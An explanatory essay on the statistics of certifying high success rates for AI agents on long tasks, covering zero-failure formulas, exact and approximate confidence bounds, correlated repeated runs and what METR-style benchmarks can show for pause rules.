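# Sample sizes needed to certify high success rates for AI agents on long tasks

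## What it means to certify a success rate on long tasks

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as a command line and a web browser to work through a task without a person directing each step. The length of task that agents can finish has become one of the main measures of progress in AI. The best-known figures come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits METR's chart of these figures with helping to set off calls for a slowdown. Some proposals would pause AI development once agents can do long research tasks alone with high reliability. To apply such a rule, testers have to show how reliable an agent is from a limited number of attempts.

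An agent that completes all five of the longest tasks in a test scores 100 percent on them, but that is weak evidence of how often it would succeed on further tasks. An agent that fails one long task in five still completes five in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and one that fails half of them does so about once in 32 tests. Five successes therefore make a success rate below one half hard to believe, but they are consistent with rates of 80, 95 or 99 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence, they show only that the rate is at least 55 percent, and even that depends on where the five tasks came from.

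### Success rate, task length and time horizon

A trial is one attempt by one agent at one task, and it ends in a pass or a fail. Some tasks produce a continuous score, so testers have to choose a passing score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's method, set the passing score at human performance. For seven machine-learning research tasks, an agent passed if it matched the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

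The success rate is the probability that an agent completes a task drawn at random from a stated set of tasks. Because it is an average over the set, it can hide large differences between tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its overall success rate was near 50 percent, but a user could learn little from that about any one task.

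Task length means the time a skilled human would need, so an agent that has run for eight hours has not necessarily done an eight-hour task. Agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and their speed varies with the model, the set-up and the company running the computers. Measuring tasks in human time lets testers compare all agents on one scale of difficulty.

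An "eight-hour task" is one that somebody measured or judged to take a person about eight hours, and such figures contain errors. METR typically has about four people attempt a task and averages the times of those who succeed, but it had no valid human times for 29 percent of the 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed, so it relied on an expert's estimate for those. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical variation between people would move the results by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

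Here, a long task is a single connected piece of work that would take a skilled human about eight hours or more. Kwa and colleagues give the example of making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips, without breaking any of its functions. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each work on one problem without speaking to one another. In a long task such as debugging a complicated system, each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. An early mistake can also spoil everything after it, so a thousand successes on short tasks do not show how often an agent would succeed on long ones.

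An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed at a given rate. Nguyen and Fithian write *p*(*t*) for an agent's success rate on tasks of length *t*, assume that it falls steadily as *t* grows, and define the time horizon at rate *q* as the length *t* at which *p*(*t*) = *q*. Under this assumption, an agent succeeds on at least 95 percent of eight-hour tasks exactly when its 95 percent time horizon is eight hours or more. The chosen rate makes a large difference. Kwa and colleagues found 80 percent time horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones.

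### Estimating, certifying and ruling out

Suppose now that the agent passes three of its five tasks. The best single estimate of its success rate is 60 percent. To show how far off that estimate may be, testers use a confidence bound, a limit computed from the data by a method that is wrong in at most a stated share of repeated tests, here 5 percent.

The lower bound is the true success rate at which a result at least this good would occur 5 percent of the time. For five passes out of five, it is the rate *p* at which *p*⁵ = 0.05, which is about 0.55. An agent with any lower rate would produce five straight passes less than 5 percent of the time. The bound is one-sided, meaning that the whole 5 percent allowance covers the risk of setting the bound above the true rate. Over many tests, the method gives a bound no higher than the true rate at least 95 percent of the time. The 95 percent is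 not the probability that this agent's rate is above 55 percent, which would also depend on prior beliefs about the agent.

Certifying a success rate means showing that the lower confidence bound on that rate is at or above the required level. Five passes out of five are enough to certify a success rate of 50 percent, but not 80 percent.

A test rules out a required success rate when the upper bound on the agent's true rate is below it. On a test of five tasks, an agent with a true rate of 80 percent would pass one or none less than 1 percent of the time, so a single pass rules out 80 percent. Two passes do not, because an 80 percent agent would pass two or fewer about 6 percent of the time. With three passes, the lower bound is 19 percent and the upper bound is 92 percent, so the test neither certifies 80 percent nor rules it out. Small tests often end this way, and people easily mistake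 a failure to certify for a finding that the agent falls short.

A good agent should also have a fair chance of passing the test. Power is the probability that an agent which meets the standard passes. Suppose the standard is a 50 percent success rate and the test requires success in all five trials. The power is then 33 percent for an agent with a true success rate of 80 percent, and 77 percent for one with a true rate of 95 percent. Testers can raise the power by running more trials and allowing a few failures.

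Evaluators can rule out a high success rate only if the agent fails some tasks. After five passes in five, the upper bound is 100 percent, and more tasks of the same difficulty won't lower it much if the agent passes nearly all of those too. METR (2026) had this problem when testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 before release. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to give a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but could not obtain one. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects of several weeks. It based that judgement partly on the trend across earlier models and on a small amount of information from Anthropic, so the judgement was an informed opinion, not a statistical bound. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that tests hard enough to give an upper bound become more expensive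 to make with each generation of models.

### The set of tasks behind the number

This arithmetic assumes that testers drew the five tasks at random from a larger set, in which case the 55 percent bound applies to that set. If they instead chose tasks that were ready to run or easy to grade by computer, the calculation still gives 55 percent, but it is unclear which set of tasks the bound describes. Anyone issuing a certificate therefore has to define the set first and then sample from it at random.

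Existing benchmarks only approximate this. Thomas Kwa, first author of the time-horizon paper, wrote for METR in January 2026 that its staff, like most benchmark makers, mostly build tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within a year or two. He added that the population of tasks from which the suite comes is not very well defined. The first item on Nguyen and Fithian's checklist for judging time horizons is whether the tasks represent real ones. They assume that the tasks do, so that they can study other questions.

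There are good reasons to doubt that success on METR's tasks carries over to real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and precisely specified, and a computer can grade them. Real projects often lack automatic grading, and they involve other people, limited resources, circumstances that change halfway through and knowledge that a newcomer lacks. On a small set of changes to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor eight hours could take a maintainer between about half an hour and an hour and a half. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, although two of the six lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

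Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark-based 80 percent time horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. His benchmark figures are extrapolated from a capabilities index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But even if the gap were a third that size, an agent with a benchmark horizon of one workday would have a horizon of less than an hour on the companies' internal work.

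A certified success rate also applies only to the kind of work tested. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's own researchers use coding agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports figures from that study, giving a success rate of 79 percent for checking on training runs and a failure rate of 75 percent for complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models). Both are jobs at one AI company, and the differences are larger between less similar kinds of work. Kwa reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work.

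The result also depends on the model's set-up. METR tests a model together with a scaffold, the surrounding program that gives it tools and manages its steps, and with a limit on how much text it may process. A different scaffold or a larger limit makes a different agent. If one set-up reaches 95 percent, that shows an agent can be that reliable, even if other set-ups score lower. A finding that agents fall short goes out of date sooner, because a better set-up or a newer model may reach 95 percent.

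Few long tasks are available for any of these purposes. The suite in the original paper had 66 tasks of 30 seconds or less, 97 between one minute and 30 hours, and only seven eight-hour research problems. Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that there are far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and that their human times are more often guesses. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even an enlarged suite was nearly saturated, meaning that the best agents already passed most of it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people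 far longer. The models did badly on some of the work that called for judgement; METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

### Why 80, 95 or 99 percent

The required success rate depends on how long people want to leave an agent alone. If failures are independent, an agent with success rate *p* first fails, on average, at task number 1/(1 − *p*). This is the fifth task at 80 percent, the twentieth at 95 percent and the hundredth at 99 percent. If each task would take a person eight hours, the first failure comes after about one, four or twenty working weeks of human labour, respectively. If a project consists of ten such tasks and every one must succeed, the agent completes it 11 percent of the time with a success rate of 80 percent, 60 percent of the time with 95 percent and 90 percent of the time with 99 percent.

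A much lower success rate may be enough when a person can easily see that an attempt has failed, since the agent can try again. In research, failure is often harder to see, because a flawed experiment can look sound, and later work then builds on it. Kwa estimates that tasks where errors are serious and hard to detect need a success rate of 98 percent or more before automating them is worthwhile. He also estimates that measuring 99 percent reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. METR's suite had 228 tasks in all before the November additions.

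## How many trials certify 80, 95 or 99 percent

METR's figure of about 300 tasks for 99 percent reliability agrees with a short calculation, which assumes that tasks are sampled at random from the stated set and that trials are independent. Repeated runs of one task, or runs on similar tasks, provide less information than independent trials, so in practice the calculated counts are minimums.

### The zero-failure formula

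The cheapest certificate comes from an agent that passes every trial. If its true success rate is *r*, the probability that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is *r*ⁿ. Testers who want to certify a rate *p* have to make sure that an agent below *p* would rarely produce such a record. Among the agents that fall short, the likeliest to slip through is one with a rate just under *p*, and its chance of a clean record is just under *p*ⁿ. The test therefore delivers 95 percent confidence when

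*p*ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(*p*) ≤ ln(0.05). Since *p* is less than one, ln(*p*) is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(*p*).

To certify a success rate p with 95 percent confidence, testers need ln(0.05)/ln(p) trials, rounded up, and every trial must succeed. For 80 percent, the formula gives −2.996/−0.223, or about 13.4, so they need 14 trials. They need 29 trials for 90 percent, 59 for 95 percent, 299 for 99 percent and 2,995 for 99.9 percent.

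Raising the success rate that a rule requires from 95 to 99 percent adds many more trials than raising the confidence level by the same amount. With both at 95 percent, the formula gives 59 trials. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 raises the confidence to 99 percent and the number of trials to 90. Keeping the confidence at 95 percent and raising the success rate to 99 percent takes 299 trials.

### The rule of three

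The formula has a simple approximation when the success rate is high. If *f* is the failure rate, 1 − *p*, then −ln(1 − *f*) = *f* + *f*²/2 + *f*³/3 + …, and when *f* is small the terms after the first are negligible. The number of trials needed is then about 2.996/*f*, or roughly 3/*f*. Conversely, *n* trials without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

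"If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983), published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, made the rule widely known. "Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred" (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) brought it to surgeons' attention when endoscopic surgery was spreading quickly and surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. Under the rule, a surgeon with 60 such operations and no deaths could conclude only that the death rate was at most about 5 percent. Likewise, a developer whose agent succeeds on 60 long tasks in a row can certify a success rate of about 95 percent, but no higher.

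Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for more than 30 trials. To certify 99 percent success, the rule requires 300 trials and the exact calculation 299. For 95 percent, the numbers are 60 and 59. The rule always overestimates the upper limit on the failure rate, and the error grows as the number of trials falls. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for robots, gives an exact limit of 5.8 percent after 50 trials without a failure, where the rule gives 6 percent, and 13.9 percent after 20, where the rule gives 15. After five trials without a failure, the exact limit is 45 percent and the rule gives 60.

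After *n* straight successes, the exact lower bound on the success rate is the value of *p* that solves *p*ⁿ = 0.05, which is 0.05 to the power 1/*n*. The bound is 55 percent after five successes, about 81 percent after 14 and about 91 percent after 31. Five, 14 and 31 are all counts of long tasks in METR's suites. An agent that completed all 31 long tasks would therefore be certified at 90 percent, but it would need 28 more successes, without a failure, to be certified at 95 percent.

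### When the agent fails some trials

Clopper and Pearson published the general method in 1934. Suppose the agent fails *k* of *n* trials. The lower bound works as it does for a clean record, except that a result at least as good now means *k* failures or fewer. With one failure allowed, that can happen in only two ways, no failures or exactly one, so the test certifies *p* if

*p*ⁿ + *n*(1 − *p*)*p*ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

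An agent with a success rate of *p* = 0.95 would pass all of 93 trials about 0.8 percent of the time and fail exactly one about 4.2 percent of the time. The total is just under 5 percent, so 93 trials are enough when one fails. With 92 trials the total is 5.2 percent, which is too high. Each further failure adds another binomial term to the sum. The answer has no simple formula once the record contains both passes and failures, but Thulin (2013) notes in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that most statistical software computes it.

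The smallest numbers of trials that certify each rate, at 95 percent confidence, are as follows.

| Success rate to certify | No failures | 1 failure | 2 failures | 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 14 | 22 | 30 | 37 |
| 90 percent | 29 | 46 | 61 | 76 |
| 95 percent | 59 | 93 | 124 | 153 |
| 99 percent | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |

Certifying 95 percent takes 34 more trials if there is one failure, and certifying 99 percent takes 174 more. One failure lowers the certified rate most in small tests. The rate falls from 55 to 34 percent on five tasks and from 81 to 70 percent on 14. On 31 tasks it falls from 91 to 86 percent, which is too low to certify 90 percent.

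The observed success rate also has to be well above the rate being certified. An agent that fails 3 of 153 trials scores 98 percent, which is enough to certify 95 percent. This margin shrinks slowly as the number of trials grows. With 1,000 trials, an agent could fail 38, scoring 96.2 percent, and still be certified at 95 percent.

Published tables of this kind differ because they use different confidence levels or types of interval. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating control policies learned by trial and error, tabulates the trials needed to show a failure rate of at most 5 percent in a simulated robot. It gives 45, 77, 105 and 132 trials for zero to three failures, compared with 59, 93, 124 and 153 in the table above, because it uses 90 percent confidence rather than 95. Many papers instead report a two-sided interval, which splits the 5 percent chance of error between the lower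 and upper limits. For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* reports a two-sided lower limit of 83.2 percent; the one-sided limit is 86.1 percent. Certifying 80, 95 and 99 percent with a two-sided interval would take 17, 72 and 368 trials without a failure. The one-sided limit is the natural choice for a certificate, which concerns only the lower limit, but a rule that specifies only "95 percent confidence" could mean either.

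### The chance that a good agent passes

The zero-failure test uses the fewest trials, but it often fails agents that exceed the standard. For a standard of 95 percent, an agent must pass 59 trials in a row. An agent with a true success rate of 99 percent does this with probability 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55 percent. For a standard of 99 percent, the requirement is 299 straight passes. An agent with a true rate of 99.5 percent has only about a 22 percent chance of meeting it, even though it fails half as often as the standard permits.

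The next table shows how much it helps to use a longer test that allows some failures. It gives four agents' chances of passing, using the numbers of trials from the table above.

| Success rate to certify | Agent's true rate | No failures allowed | 1 allowed | 2 allowed | 3 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 95 percent | 49% | 70% | 81% | 89% |
| 95 percent | 99 percent | 55% | 76% | 87% | 93% |
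| 99 percent | 99.5 percent | 22% | 32% | 39% | 46% |
| 99 percent | 99.9 percent | 74% | 92% | 97% | 99% |

Statisticians often plan for a power of at least 80 percent, which here means at least an 80 percent chance that the agent passes. To reach that for the agent at 99 percent against a standard of 95, the test needs 124 trials, about twice the bare minimum. For the agent at 99.5 percent against a standard of 99, even 773 trials give less than a 50 percent chance of passing. Reaching 80 percent would take about 1,940 trials, with up to 12 failures allowed.

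The number of trials needed depends mostly on the ratio between the agent's failure rate and the failure rate the standard permits. An agent that fails a fifth as often as permitted can pass a test of moderate size, but the number of trials grows very fast as the agent's true success rate approaches the standard. Certifying 95 percent with 80 percent power takes roughly 600 trials if the agent's true rate is 97 percent and roughly 2,700 if it is 96. The method deliberately gives an agent at exactly 95 percent at most a 5 percent chance of passing, however long the test. In practice, only agents at about 98 or 99 percent will earn a 95 percent certificate. A pause rule that took effect only on certification would therefore let many agents above 95 percent through before it was triggered.

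Testers have to fix the number of trials and the permitted failures before they start. Suppose they plan for 59 clean trials, see one failure, and continue to 93 because the second column allows one failure at that number. An agent with a true success rate of 95 percent then has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5 percent to 7.5 percent. Sequential tests, which set rules for stopping early or continuing, are designed to avoid this error.

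### Ruling out is cheaper

Three failures in ten trials are enough to rule out a success rate of 95 percent at 95 percent confidence. An agent with that success rate would fail three or more of ten trials only 1.2 percent of the time. After three failures in ten, the upper bound on the tested agent's success rate is 91 percent. Two failures in seven trials also suffice, as do three in 16 or four in 28. A single failure in the first five trials, or two in 35, is enough to rule out 99 percent. Certifying 95 percent at the same confidence takes at least 59 trials, but ruling it out can take seven or fewer.

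A failure is stronger evidence about an agent's success rate than a pass, because any fairly good agent is expected to pass most trials. Suppose testers are trying to tell whether an agent succeeds 99 or 95 percent of the time. A 99 percent agent is only 1.04 times as likely as a 95 percent agent to pass a given trial, but the 95 percent agent is five times as likely to fail it. One failure is therefore as much evidence for the 95 percent rate as 39 passes are for the 99 percent rate.

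Ruling out a 95 percent success rate takes few trials only if the agent falls well short of it. If the agent's true rate is 50 percent, a test of seven trials will rule out 95 percent about 94 percent of the time. If its true rate is 80 percent, testers need 27 trials for an 80 percent chance of ruling out 95, less than a quarter of the 124 needed to certify a 99 percent agent at the 95 percent standard with similar power. At a true rate of 90 percent they need about 170, so ruling out a standard, like certifying it, takes many trials when the agent's true rate is close to it.

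Evaluators already use the zero-failure formula in reverse, for tasks they hope an agent cannot do. After *n* attempts without a success, they can put the success rate below about 3/*n*. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies what such a record shows about dangerous tasks with several steps, such as an agent setting up its own infrastructure. Testers split the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. If the agent fails ten attempts at each of four milestones, 40 in all, they can conclude with 97.5 percent confidence that it has at most a 1 percent chance of completing the whole task in up to 169 further attempts at single milestones, provided that every failure sends it back to the beginning. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same bound holds for only ten further attempts. Both figures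 also assume that the agent does no better at any milestone in real use than it did from the prepared state, which the test does not check.

By comparison, it would take 368 failed attempts at the whole task to show, with the same confidence, that the chance of success is at most 1 percent. Splitting the task helps so much because the chance of completing it is the product of the chances at each step, and the product of four fairly small numbers is very small. Splitting doesn't help testers certify a high success rate. To certify 95 percent on a task with four steps, they would need 59 trials of each step without a failure, since any one of the four might be the weak point. That is about as much work as 59 trials of the whole task.

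### The textbook interval and the Wilson interval

Many evaluations of language models use the interval found in most introductory statistics books instead of either of these exact bounds. That interval is the observed success rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / *n*), which relies on a normal approximation to the distribution of the observed rate. When the agent passes every trial, the observed rate is 1, the expression under the root is zero, and the interval has no width. An agent that passed its only trial would therefore have a certified success rate of 100 percent.

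Medical researchers faced the same difficulty when a treatment had caused no harm so far. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) points out that the usual approximate methods cannot be applied in such cases, and that studies commonly omitted the interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports the same problem in tests of language models. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation in large samples.) On a tool-use test of 20 questions, some of the textbook intervals had zero width and others extended beyond 0 or 100 percent. In simulated evaluations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true success rate 95 percent of the time did so 92.5 percent of the time.

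That shortfall is an average over agents whose success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. The method does much worse near the top of the range, which is where certification matters. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) gives the example of a factory where 0.5 percent of items are defective, and the arithmetic is identical for an agent that succeeds 99.5 percent of the time. The textbook interval contains the true rate 94.5 percent of the time with 591 trials, but only 79.2 percent of the time with 592. The drop occurs because about 15 percent of records have exactly one failure, and at 592 trials the interval for those records becomes just too narrow to reach the true rate. Nearly all the misses at 592 trials make the agent look more reliable than it is, which is the dangerous direction for a certificate.

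Both papers recommend an interval that Wilson introduced in 1927. The textbook method estimates random variation from the observed success rate, so its interval shrinks to zero width when every trial passes. Wilson's method instead calculates the variation that each possible true rate would produce, and keeps every rate for which the observed result is not too far away. After *n* straight passes, its lower limit is *n*/(*n* + *z*²), where *z* is 1.96 for a two-sided 95 percent interval and 1.645 for a one-sided bound.

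*AgentAssay* (2026), a system for testing whether changes to an agent have made it worse, uses the Wilson interval to reach one of three verdicts: pass, fail or inconclusive. In its worked example, an agent runs 50 trials against a threshold of 85 percent. The lower limit of the interval is 78.9 percent, so the verdict is inconclusive. Under the exact one-sided method, an agent could fail at most three of 50 trials and still pass at that threshold.

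The one-sided Wilson bound certifies 80, 95 and 99 percent after 11, 52 and 268 clean trials, compared with 14, 59 and 299 for the exact method, but its error rate is too high. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 95 percent passes 52 trials in a row 6.9 percent of the time, more than the 5 percent allowed at 95 percent confidence. For 80 percent, the error rate is 8.6 percent. Thulin leaves the one-sided Wilson bound out of his comparison because it performs so poorly. The two-sided version is safer for high success rates, but it needs 16, 73 and 381 clean trials, which for 95 and 99 percent is slightly more than the exact two-sided method needs.

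### Are exact bounds too cautious?

Brown and colleagues call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative", and Bowyer and colleagues also advise against it. The interval guarantees at least 95 percent confidence whatever the true rate. Because the number of failures is a whole number, the actual confidence is usually higher, and the interval is wider than it needs to be to contain the true rate 95 percent of the time on average.

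Thulin found that, with *n* trials, the exact two-sided interval is wider than the leading alternatives by about 1/*n*, and the exact one-sided bound lies further from the true rate than good approximate bounds by about 1/(2*n*). The one-sided difference is 0.8 of a percentage point with 59 trials and less than 0.2 with 299. For an agent whose true rate is 95 percent, a two-sided interval five points wide requires 329 trials with the exact method, about 40 more than with an approximate interval based on a standard Bayesian method.

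An extra 40 long tasks would be a serious expense, but the objection has much less force against a certification test, because the testers choose the number of trials to suit the standard. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 80 percent passes the 14-trial test 4.4 percent of the time. The figure is 4.8 percent for an agent at 95 percent in the 59-trial test, and just under 5 percent for one at 99 percent in the 299-trial test. The tests therefore use almost all of the 5 percent allowance, and a better formula couldn't save even one trial. For example, an agent at 95 percent passes 58 trials in a row 5.1 percent of the time. Since a clean record is the best possible result, any fixed rule that certified agents after 58 trials would break the 5 percent limit.

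One way around this, described in *Physical AI*, is to add a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, which compensates for the count moving in whole steps. The resulting bounds are tighter than Clopper and Pearson's. But two laboratories with identical records could then reach different verdicts, and a government would probably struggle to defend a pause, or a refusal to pause, on that basis.

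The approximate methods need fewer trials because their error rate can exceed 5 percent for some agents, and the excess is worst at very high and very low success rates. Thulin examined true rates between 1 and 99 percent. With 250 trials, a nominal 95 percent interval contained the true rate as little as 93 percent of the time with Wilson's method and 88 percent with the Bayesian one. Even with 2,000 trials, neither method stayed above 94 percent across the whole range. The intervals can also underestimate the agent. By Brown and colleagues' formula, if an agent with a true rate of about 99.8 percent is tested 100 times, the two-sided Wilson interval misses that rate 16 percent of the time. A single failure in the 100 trials is enough to put the upper limit below the true rate, which accounts for every miss.

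Someone comparing many models on many benchmarks can reasonably accept errors that average out. But a pause rule would apply one threshold to a few agents, all near the top of the range, and the developer and the public would want to know the error rate at that threshold. Thulin notes that some regulators already require exact intervals for this reason. If 59 or 299 trials are too many, using fewer requires additional assumptions, such as prior beliefs about the agent or a model of how success falls with task length.

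## Repeated runs, similar tasks and grading mistakes

Testers who have too few long tasks can run each one several times. METR has typically had a model attempt each task eight times, which makes 248 runs for 31 long tasks. If an agent passed all 248, the zero-failure formula would certify a success rate of 98.8 percent. But the formula assumes that trials are independent, and an agent that lacks a skill a task needs will usually fail all eight runs of that task. If each task counts as one trial, the same results certify a success rate of only 91 percent.

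### Eight runs on one task

Repeated runs of the same task can agree closely. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passes the mixed tasks half the time, its overall success rate is 50 percent, but it has an 83 percent chance of passing a task again after passing it once.

The usual measure of this agreement is the correlation within tasks, ρ (rho), which is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. GPT-5's success rate is 100 percent on a third of the tasks, 50 percent on another third and 0 percent on the rest. These rates average 50 percent, and their variance is (0.5² + 0² + 0.5²)/3, or about 0.167. A single run with a 50 percent chance of success has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so ρ is 0.167/0.25, or about 0.67. It would be 0 if GPT-5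 had the same chance of success on every task, and 1 if it always passed some tasks and always failed the others.

With *m* runs on each task, the variance of the average score is larger than it would be for the same number of independent trials. The ratio between the two is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With eight runs per task and a ρ of 0.67, the design effect is about 5.7. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, so 248 runs on 31 tasks are equivalent to about 44 independent trials. More repeats would add little, because each task can count as at most 1/ρ trials, or about 1.5 here, which limits the 31 tasks to about 46. METR now launches six runs per task instead of eight, which at this correlation lowers the effective sample size only from 44 to 43.

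Other benchmarks show similar or stronger correlations. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 passed 241 tasks every time and failed 106 every time. Its average score was 66.5 percent, with a standard error of 1.9 points. About 610 independent trials would give the same standard error, but the agent made 10,140 runs. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80 percent of the problems. The correlation between runs of the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across models, with a median of 0.74. For the median model, even unlimited repeats would make the confidence interval only 14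 percent narrower than running each problem once.

Neither benchmark consists of long tasks. A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a random slip, which could lower the correlation, so testers would have to measure the correlation on the tasks they use. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per task are enough to measure it.

They also worked out how to divide a fixed budget between new tasks and repeated runs. The best number of runs per task is the square root of (*W*/*B*) × (cost of a new task/cost of a run), where *W* is the average variance between runs on the same task and *B* is the variance between tasks. In the GPT-5 example *W*/*B* is 0.5, so eight runs per task would be best if a new task cost about 128 times as much as a run. That ratio may be realistic for long tasks, since experts have to build them and then spend days timing them. But this formula gives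 the most precise estimate of the average, and a certificate needs something else.

### What a clean record can certify

The effective sample size comes from a formula about variance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* makes the point that putting it into a binomial formula is only a rough approximation. That 2026 paper recommends the beta-binomial model instead. In this model, each task has its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), and the runs on that task are independent trials at that rate. If the average success rate is μ, the probability that an agent passes all *m* runs on a task is the product, for *j* from 0 to *m* − 1, of

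(μ(1 − ρ) + *j*ρ) / (1 − ρ + *j*ρ).

The first factor is μ, the chance of passing the first run. Each later factor is closer to 1, because each pass is further evidence that the agent can do this particular task. With μ at 95 percent and ρ at 0.67, an agent has a 90 percent chance of passing all eight runs on a task, compared with 66 percent if the runs were independent.

Under this model, certifying 95 percent requires 30 tasks with eight runs each and no failures. The cruder design-effect method requires 42 tasks. Both numbers depend on ρ. The beta-binomial model requires 47 tasks if ρ is 0.9 but only ten if it is 0.1. In March 2026 METR fitted several alternative models to its data, including a beta-binomial model that set ρ at 0.1 for tasks of a given length. GPT-5's results, which come from tasks of fairly similar length, suggest a much higher value.

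A record with no failures gives no information about ρ, because there is no variation to divide between tasks and runs. The agent might have a small chance of failing any task, or it might always fail one kind of task that the testers did not sample. In the second case, repeating the tasks it can do would never reveal the weakness. Testers who don't want to assume a value of ρ therefore need 59 different tasks to certify 95 percent, however many times they run each one.

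When there are some failures, testers can estimate the effect of the correlation from the results themselves. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gave the first widely used account of how to do this for language models, borrowing a method called clustered standard errors from the social sciences. The formula is

SE² = SE₀² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*),

where SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, *n* is the number of results, *s̄* is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different results from the same group. If results within a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

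For repeated runs, Miller advises averaging the results on each task first and calculating the standard error from those averages. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) explains that if a tester comparing two models counts every repeat as a new trial, they can make a difference look as statistically significant as they like by running the same questions more times.

Clustered standard errors have the same weakness as the textbook interval. When every run passes, every term in the formula is zero, so the estimated uncertainty is also zero. They are useful for comparing models with mid-range success rates, but not for certifying an agent that has hardly failed.

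### Similar tasks

Different tasks can also be too alike to count as separate trials. METR's suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of one to 20 somewhat similar tasks each. METR gives tasks from large families less weight. The design effect applies here too, with *m* as the number of tasks in a family and ρ as the correlation within families.

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on the maintenance of industrial equipment, is an extreme case. It has about 45 questions generated from each maintenance rule. Results on questions from the same rule had a correlation of about 0.90, which gives a design effect of about 40. The whole benchmark therefore provides only as much information as about 130 independent questions. For a model scoring 75 percent, the margin of error was 7.5 points, compared with 1.2 points if the questions had been independent.

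Suppose an agent passes 60 long tasks, made up of 20 families of three, without a failure. If the outcomes of all 60 tasks are independent, this record certifies a success rate of at least 95 percent. If an agent that can do one task in a family can always do the other two, there are only 20 independent trials, and the record certifies at least 86 percent.

A narrow set of tasks can also leave out work that an agent does badly. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 69 percent of its runs on retail tasks but only 8 percent on car insurance tasks, although both involve talking to a customer, following a written policy and updating records. Testing the agent only on retail tasks, even thousands of them, would not have revealed its low pass rate on car insurance.

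This is why METR's estimate of 300 tasks for 99 percent reliability requires the tasks to be realistic as well as diverse. No number of tasks will be enough if the benchmark leaves out the kind the agent fails at, perhaps because a computer can't grade it.

### Success on every repeat

Alongside the average success rate over tasks, some benchmarks report pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. The measure comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of customer-service agents. If the agent passes *c* of *n* runs on a task, an unbiased estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* passes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* runs from all *n*. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses the single-attempt success rate to measure capability and the share of tasks passed on every run to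 measure reliability.

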